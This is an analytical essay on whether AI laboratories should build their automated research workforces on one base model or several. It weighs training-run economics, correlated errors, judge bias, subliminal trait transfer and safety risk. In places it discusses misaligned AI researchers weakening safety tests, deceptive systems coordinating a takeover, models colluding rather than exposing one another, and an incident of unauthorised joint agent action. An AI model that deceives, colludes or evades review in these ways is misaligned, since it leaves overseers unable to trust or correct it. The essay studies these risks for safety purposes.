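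Hubinger expected that when a laboratory uses its first advanced system to build the next one, the two will be alike, especially if the next one is a fine-tune of the first. OpenAI seems to have released no new base in the roughly 14 months between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* implies that GPT-5 and its four successors up to GPT-5.4 all came from further work on older bases. Even a fully retrained base can reuse its predecessor's data, code and graders, so it may inherit more than "fully retrained" suggests.

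Eventually training becomes cheap enough for smaller and less cautious developers to match the first advanced system. Hubinger expected the leaders to be far ahead by then. In May 2026 open models were only four months behind the best closed ones, according to a headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But if automated research sped up the leaders tenfold, they would progress as far in four months as they now do in forty. A follower without automated researchers would keep falling further behind. So today's small lag is a poor guide to how much latecomers would matter in a fast takeoff.

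### Same algorithms, different training

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected. He expected systems to use the same algorithms but very different fine-tuning data, and he thought fine-tuning has a large effect on whether a system does what its developers intend. Hubinger replied that fine-tuning matters only up to a point. In his view, once a system is general enough to do every job, further training for one job mostly directs it to that job. All its versions would share the training that made it general.

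Shah and Hubinger could both be describing a workforce built from a single base model. They disagree about how much the last stage of training changes the models in it, and the experiments on models fine-tuned from the same base don't settle this. Such models inherit many of the base's mistakes, but changing the random seed in fine-tuning was enough to make some cognitive biases appear or disappear.

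Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, thought that once people had seen training from scratch work, somebody would repeat it, whatever the cost. He was right, since several companies now pretrain their own frontier models. But a rival's base is of little use to a laboratory that isn't allowed to develop its own models with it. Byrnes also leaned towards the view that fine-tuning can produce "more-or-less a different model". If it can, a laboratory has less need of a second base, but the evidence for this is much weaker than for his first claim.

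Shah asked what a "heterogeneous unipolar takeoff" could be, since in a unipolar takeoff one organisation is far ahead of all the others. Hubinger answered that it would be a takeoff in which one human organisation produces many different AI systems. A leading laboratory with a multi-base workforce would be a modest example. Hubinger found the opposite quite plausible, with many organisations making slow progress using systems that are all basically the same. None of his five reasons requires a fast takeoff, but a fast one would add to the pressure on a laboratory to keep a single base.

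### A second base that arrives too late

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether long training runs would stop research from accelerating after full automation. It puts a leading model's training run at about three months. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues gave a figure of three months or more.

By Forethought's median estimate, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Retraining raises this to six, because the laboratory uses one doubling to halve the length of its training runs instead of making its models smarter. Acceleration then takes about 20 per cent longer, and runs get shorter as progress speeds up. This assumes the laboratory can split a run into enough parallel work to finish it in half the time.

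The change is more sudden in Forethought's spreadsheet model. Full automation arrives while training runs are still long, and software efficiency is doubling roughly once a month, about ten times as fast as in 2025. The table shows how many months pass before capabilities in the model become infinite. In reality they would reach some limit first.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run takes 100 days | Retraining, first run takes 30 days |
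|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Forethought presents this as a rough research note, and the ratios between the columns are more useful than the dates. With 100-day runs, retraining makes the process take more than three times as long. A laboratory in a hurry would therefore look for improvements it can make while keeping its existing base. Better prompts, better tools and cheaper ways of running a model take effect at once, and fine-tuning may be almost as quick. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could avoid long training runs by repeatedly improving the same model after pretraining.

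A base model also goes out of date while it trains. If software efficiency doubles every d days, a run that takes T days ends with a recipe that is less efficient than the newest one by a factor of

2^(T/d)

Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of about 4.5 months for current progress in training efficiency. At that rate, by the end of a 100-day training run, the newest methods are 1.7 times as efficient as those the run started with. If efficiency doubled every month, they would be about 10 times as efficient.

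Suppose a laboratory uses its one large cluster of chips to train base A and then base B, for 100 days each. At today's pace, B's recipe is 1.7 times as efficient as A's, and the two could work side by side. If efficiency doubles every month, B's recipe is 10 times as efficient, so A is obsolete as soon as B is ready. The laboratory has then replaced its base instead of adding a second one. It could avoid this only by splitting the cluster and training both at once.

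Shorter training runs would narrow the gap between consecutive bases. At one doubling a month, bases would be a factor of 2 apart with 30-day runs and a factor of 1.3 apart with 10-day runs. The laboratory could then keep its last two or three bases at work together, and it could try a different recipe without tying up the cluster for months.

So far, runs have become longer. Epoch AI found that training times for frontier language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and estimated that runs of more than about nine months are inefficient. A short calculation shows why faster progress should lower that limit. A run that must finish by a certain date has to begin T earlier, with the methods and chips available then. If these improve at a continuous rate r, the effective compute of the run is proportional to

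T × e^(−rT)

which is greatest when T = 1/r. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that hardware becomes 1.35 times better value. This makes r equal to ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.4 a year, and the best length 8.6 months, the same as Epoch AI's median estimate. If software efficiency doubles every month, the best length is only about six weeks.

If a laboratory always uses the best run length and starts each run as soon as the last one ends, consecutive bases are a factor of e (about 2.7) apart, however fast progress is. The older base therefore falls no further behind with each generation than it would in a slow takeoff. A laboratory that sees the takeoff coming and shortens its runs could thus keep a second base in use, but one that automates its research suddenly, with 100-day runs still under way, probably could not.

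### What a racing developer gives up

Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 one week after Anthropic launched its latest model. Companies can time their launches, so a week between releases doesn't mean that their research is a week apart. Still, the three months a laboratory might lose by splitting its training budget is a long time in such a race. Google missed three release deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro in 2026, and by August, Fortune (2026) was describing the company as a former front-runner that had lost ground to OpenAI and Anthropic.

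Computing power is so scarce that developers abandon products to get more of it. The Decoder reports that OpenAI shut down its Sora video generator to free computing power for other models. A manager who asked for a second base model would have to show that it was a better use of that power than strengthening the first.

The benefit of a second base model is hard to show because the loss is immediate and visible in benchmark scores, while the gain comes later, if at all, as avoided mistakes and earlier ideas. A laboratory with only one base also cannot tell what it would have found with a second.

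Suppose splitting the training budget sets a laboratory back one doubling of effective compute, and a mixed workforce then makes its software progress 10 per cent faster. If its rivals progress at a steady rate, it catches up after they have made ten doublings. If better software also speeds up research, it may never catch up. On Forethought's median estimate, the pace of progress doubles with every five doublings, so a laboratory one doubling behind works at 2^(−1/5), or 87 per cent, of its rivals' pace. Mixing must make it 15 per cent faster to keep the gap from widening. If the pace doubles with every two doublings, mixing must make it 41 per cent faster. These figures treat halving the training budget as equivalent to losing one doubling of software progress, which is only roughly true.

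The laboratory could instead keep its main run at full size and make room for the second by cutting its other research, by about 11 per cent at OpenAI's 2024 proportions. If progress fell by the same amount, mixing would have to make the remaining research about 12 per cent more productive to make up the loss. No published experiment seems to have measured how much a mixed workforce speeds up AI research, so it isn't known whether real teams would gain 12 per cent, let alone 41.

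Organisations in a race do sometimes develop two designs at once. During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project worked on gun-type and implosion atomic bombs at the same time because it was unclear which would work better. A laboratory that doubts its main training recipe has a similar reason to try another. But a second design protects only against problems it doesn't share with the first. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune that Gemini 3.5 Pro was late because the company had failed to prioritise coding. A second base model developed under the same priorities would probably have been late too.

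### When more copies stop helping

A racing developer would have a stronger reason to pay for diversity if additional copies had stopped being useful. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains how this could happen. A second factory that does the same work as the first doubles the supply of goods, but a second research team that does the same work as the first adds almost nothing, because nobody needs the same idea twice. More researchers help only if they can divide the work, do the parts at the same time and put the results together. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, calls the tools and methods for doing this parallelisation technology. In his model,

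effective research = min(research effort available, research effort that can work in parallel)

Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. Automation could reverse this by making researchers plentiful very quickly. If parallelisation technology improves as fast as research effort grows, the explosive growth in standard economic models still happens. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, explosive growth happens later. If it improves more slowly than technology in general, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

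Two things limit parallel work in AI research. The first is that experiments have steps that must happen in order, which a second base doesn't change. The second is coordination. A million researchers are useful only if they make different plans, learn from each other's results and spread out over the promising directions. A second base might help with this, because copies tend to make the same plans. Trammell calls the lack of diversity among today's AI systems a severe limitation. He thinks Einstein and Bohr together may have made faster progress on quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

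Because artificial networks are much easier to change than human brains, he expects fine-tuning and continual learning, in which a model keeps learning as it works, to eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones. He therefore doesn't conclude that laboratories should train a Bohr from scratch. However, the fine-tuning experiments so far show much smaller differences.

If copies do run into this limit, a laboratory can diversify without giving up much research. For example, it might be able to run two million AI researchers but find that after the first 100,000, each additional copy mostly repeats what others are doing. It could switch off the other 1.9 million, lose very little, and use the freed computing power to train a second base. This would be worthwhile if the second base's researchers made plans that the first 100,000 had not.

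The laboratory might do better, though, to use that computing power to run more experiments or train a larger version of its main base. Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether computing power for experiments would hold back an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI-driven research compresses years of progress into months or less. If experiments are the main constraint, spare computing power should go to them first. But a shortage of experiments also makes it more valuable to choose the right ones, and a second base could help if its errors differ enough from those of the main base.

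Trammell suggests measuring the limit on how many copies are worth running by giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed period to work on the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently. The limit is reached when additional agents mostly duplicate work. A laboratory could repeat the test with some agents from a second base, and again with different fine-tunes of the first. If the fine-tunes raised the limit as much as the second base did, even a developer with computing power to spare would have little reason to pretrain another model.

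### What developers do now

No laboratory is known to have publicly described a research workforce that deliberately combines separately pretrained models. This is weak evidence that no such workforce exists, because Chan and colleagues describe companies' disclosures about automated research as incomplete and uneven, and current reporting rules either don't adequately cover internal use or don't specify what companies must measure.

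Some developers use other companies' models. Meta's engineers use Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex while Meta builds its own coding tool, MetaCode, to replace them. Mann reported in *Internal Docs Show Meta Putting Limits on Claude and Codex, Fearing Distillation* that the company restricts this use. The Next Web (2026) explains that Meta could otherwise accidentally train on a competitor's model and breach the competitor's terms of service.

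Google bars most employees from using rival coding tools, for security reasons. Some DeepMind teams use Claude Code anyway, including teams that work on Gemini, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up On AI Coding*. So models from different companies already contribute to some AI research. But the engineers wanted better tools rather than less correlated errors, and Google would prefer that they use its own. The Decoder reports that co-founder Sergey Brin required every Gemini engineer to use in-house agents for complex tasks. Once those agents are as good as Claude Code, Google will have even less reason to allow a rival's model.

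Competition also preserves some variety, because the industry has several base models even if each company uses only one. If one company's researchers all overlook an idea, a rival may find it and publish it or build it into a product. This is slow and doesn't help with flaws that all the companies share. Human researchers also carry ideas with them when they change jobs. Trammell expects AI researchers won't leave to start competitors, which could speed up progress inside a laboratory but would remove one way for the laboratory to learn how others think.

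A slower race would make a second base easier to justify. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period, and requiring adequate safety measures before development continues. If a limit applied to every developer, a laboratory at the limit could not turn more computing power into a lead, so it would lose little by using some to train a second base. But a ban on all large training runs would also prevent the second base. A laboratory that slowed down alone would have time to train one, but its rivals could use that time to get ahead.

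## Shared flaws and mutual checking

A laboratory might accept a slower or more expensive workforce if that made its AI researchers easier to trust. An AI researcher that misunderstands numerical precision wastes time, but a misaligned one, with goals its developers never intended, could do much more harm, for instance by weakening a safety test or passing its goals on to the next model. Adding researchers built on a second base model could help because they might not share those goals and might notice mistakes that other fine-tunes of the first model would accept.

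### Four consequences of similarity

Hubinger expected most advanced AI systems to be closely related, so he thought that either nearly all would be aligned or nearly all would be misaligned. Shah's argument about fine-tuning was an objection to this claim. He also expected systems to end up about equally aligned, but he thought this would happen because people would work to make them so.

Some later evidence supports Shah on fine-tuning. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning made models of three sizes much more harmful, and that further fine-tuning partly or fully reversed this. Fine-tunes of one base model can therefore differ a lot in alignment. But the researchers caused the misalignment on purpose, so the result doesn't show that ordinary specialisation would do the same.

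The second consequence Hubinger described was that AI systems would cooperate easily. He thought this would make disasters from failed coordination or bargaining between them less likely, but it is a disadvantage for a laboratory that relies on some AI researchers to report others. Shah objected that the same argument would predict easy cooperation among people, who are also built alike and often fail to cooperate. Even identical systems can come into conflict if each wants something for itself. Hubinger replied that the worst bargaining risks arise when aligned systems have to deal with misaligned ones, and he didn't expect both kinds to exist at the same time.

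Experiments with games suggest that similarity helps models coordinate. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models from the same family were better at coordinating without communication. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that telling models how similarly another agent reasons can induce cooperation. In a comparison of 25 models, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than its size or generation did. None of these games involved hiding misconduct from a developer. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents acted together in ways the company had not authorised, but the incident cannot show whether a mixed group would have behaved differently.

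Hubinger also expected fewer early warnings of deception. A deceptive system might act too soon if it feared that developers would replace it with a system that had other goals. If all the systems have the same goals, they can wait and act together when they are likely to succeed. Shah listed five ways in which people might still get a warning:

- A system too incompetent to count as aligned or misaligned does something bad.
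- A misaligned system tries to deceive people and gets caught.
- A misaligned system faces replacement and tries a plan that it knows will probably fail.
- A person demonstrates the deception.
- Another AI demonstrates it.

Shah thought that, unless capabilities jump suddenly, similarity between AIs reduces only the chance that one will expose another's deception. Hubinger answered that a coordinated plan is harder to bungle, and that replacement threatens an AI less if its successor has similar goals. Another participant compared the situation to a mutiny, in which the crew can gain strength gradually without the captain getting any warning. Shah accepted that the first attempt to take over the world might succeed, but he expected smaller deceptions first, such as an AI tricking a chief executive out of the company's money. Exposure by another AI, which Shah agreed similarity makes less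 likely, is the kind of warning that a second base model is best placed to provide.

Lastly, Hubinger argued that if later systems inherit the alignment of the first advanced system, developers have to get that alignment right before they build on it. Shah replied that later systems need not resemble the first if developers can learn from problems and correct them. Hubinger, however, expected many organisations to copy existing designs even after safety problems had appeared.

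Automated research makes this dispute more pressing, because the first system may also produce the evidence that its successor is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that writes ten papers, each with evidence that the next agent is not scheming. Together, the papers may be weaker evidence than they appear, because they could all be wrong for the same reason. The agents share weights and training, the human reviewers share biases, and the papers may share methods. A second base model would help with the agents' shared flaws, but not with a faulty method that both models use.

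### Judges that favour similar models

A reviewer can let mistakes through without any hidden goal, because it finds the same wrong answers convincing. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this with a similarity score that has the same formula as error consistency but counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of each model's confidence. For each question, observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each picked according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the figure for two equally accurate models with independent mistakes:

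chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, and m is the number of options. If both averages are 0.7 and there are four options, chance agreement is 0.52. An observed agreement of 0.64 then gives a similarity of 0.12 / 0.48, or 0.25.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers by 39 models to 8,707 exam questions, without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because accurate models earn higher marks and also tend to resemble strong judges. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 per cent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although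 Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, by 51 per cent to 41.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a related bias in four families of open-weight models. They compared different judges on answers from the same family, so that the family's general quality could not be mistaken for favouritism. Answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from judges of the same family than from other judges. Familiarity seems to explain much of this. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to that judge, token for token, and controlling for predictability reduced the effect by 61 per cent. However, the judges were inconsistent, and changed their verdict in 55 per cent of comparisons when the two answers swapped places.

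### Reviewers from another family

For a laboratory, the important question is how many bad results get past a reviewer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured the improvement from keeping only the answers that a reviewer accepts:

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose 60 per cent of a model's answers are right and a reviewer accepts 90 per cent of the right ones. If it also accepts 30 per cent of the wrong ones, 82 per cent of the answers it accepts are right, a gain of 22 points. The gain falls to 6 points if it accepts 70 per cent of the wrong ones.

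Across 37 models and nine sets of problems, Lu and colleagues found the smallest gains when models checked their own work and the largest when the reviewer came from another family. The more a reviewer's own solutions resembled those it was checking, the more wrong answers it accepted. Training for reasoning made models worse at checking themselves but better at checking models from other families. However, the study counts models of different sizes as one family, and a base model and the assistants made from it as two, so its families do not correspond to bases.

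The same weakness appears in medical questions about images. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), every model was more likely to accept its own errors than those of other models, even though it wasn't told which model had made them. A different model from the same family may not be enough of a check either. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) found that using one to audit a judge did not adequately remove biases such as following an apparent majority.

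Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested something closer to a laboratory's choice between one base model and several. The experiment used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude, each in a fresh session, found 42.7 per cent of the errors. One review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7 per cent.

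But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper and weaker model, did no better than Claude. The planted errors may also differ from the ones Claude makes naturally, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how often Claude overlooks its own mistakes.

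### More capable models, more similar mistakes

The benefit of an outside reviewer may shrink as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and harder questions did not explain it. Goel and colleagues caution that they have shown only correlations, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others without also making it less capable.

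In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found the same pattern in much newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged which of two responses was better. They were right 92 per cent of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.41 independent judges. Five small open models were right 66 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.20.

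As with the exam answer keys, faulty reference labels could account for part of the difference. If 2 per cent of the labels were wrong and the judges' other errors were independent, judges with 92 per cent accuracy would still show a correlation of about 0.23. On a second set of comparisons, where the three leading models were right only 71 per cent of the time, the correlation was 0.60. A few bad labels could not produce a correlation that high, although the judges might share a standard that differs from the one used to make the labels.

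Pairs of one leading model and one small open model had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding the five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent. But the three leading models from different companies alone did better, at 93.3 per cent. A weak model from another developer can give more independent answers than a strong one, but a simple vote may gain little from that independence.

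### Learning from each other's output

AI researchers also teach their successors, by labelling examples or writing solutions. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models improved more when they were less similar to their teachers, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. The teachers got some questions right that the larger models got wrong even when trained on correct labels. After training on the teachers' labels instead, the larger models answered 42 per cent of these questions correctly. They must have learned some of this from the teachers, which suggests that a weaker model with a different base can still be a useful teacher.

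Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait, such as a fondness for cats, by training on number sequences generated by a model that has it, but only if the two share a base model. Fine-tunes of one base model that train on each other's output could therefore pass on an unwanted trait that no filter would catch, while a separately pretrained model would not pick it up this way.

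The effect may be too fragile to spread far. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a low-rank adapter. It also depended on the prompt. They trained one Qwen model on numbers generated by a model that favoured wolves. With the system prompt used in training, it mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers about favourite animals, but without that prompt it did so in only 13 per cent. These tests used small open models, but Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They trained those models through an OpenAI service that doesn't disclose its method, so a laboratory could not safely assume that its own models are unaffected.

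### The safety case for one base

Each additional base model needs its own alignment training and its own tests, because methods that work on one model may not work on another. Anthropic's automated researchers, for example, came up with ideas that relied on peculiarities of the models they had practised on. If the safety staff stays the same size, each base model gets less attention.

The least safe member may also set the risk for the whole workforce. Suppose that each base has a probability q of a serious hidden flaw, and that both have one with probability b. If one flawed group of researchers can do the damage by itself, two bases give the laboratory two chances of having such a group. Let c be the probability that researchers on a sound base expose a flawed group in time, and assume that nobody exposes a flaw that both bases have. Mixing then reduces the risk only if

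2(q − b)(1 − c) + b < q

As long as the two bases don't always share their flaws, this simplifies to c > ½, so the sound researchers have to catch a flawed group more than half the time, however common or correlated the flaws are. If q is 10 per cent and flaws are independent, the risk is 10 per cent with one base. With two, it is 13.6 per cent if c is 30 per cent and 4.6 per cent if c is 80 per cent. If the second base gets less safety work and has a 20 per cent chance of a flaw, c has to exceed 69 per cent for two bases to lower the risk.

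Mixing base models looks much better when both groups must cooperate to cause damage, for example when a dangerous model can pass only if reviewers from both bases approve it. If each base independently has a 10 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 per cent. Whether mixing helps therefore depends on how much harm one group can do before the other reacts.

A laboratory also can't assume that each base model will be safest in a different respect. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) found that 36 of 37 alignment behaviours tended to improve or worsen together across models, with self-preservation the only exception. The less safe of two base models would therefore probably be less safe in most respects.

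Finally, one base model may be easier to inspect than several. Researchers who study a model's internal workings could spend years on the same network, and much of what they learned would probably apply to its fine-tunes. They would have to repeat much of that work for each separately pretrained base. During a fast takeoff, they might not have time to study even one base thoroughly, and a flaw they missed could be present in every AI researcher the laboratory runs.
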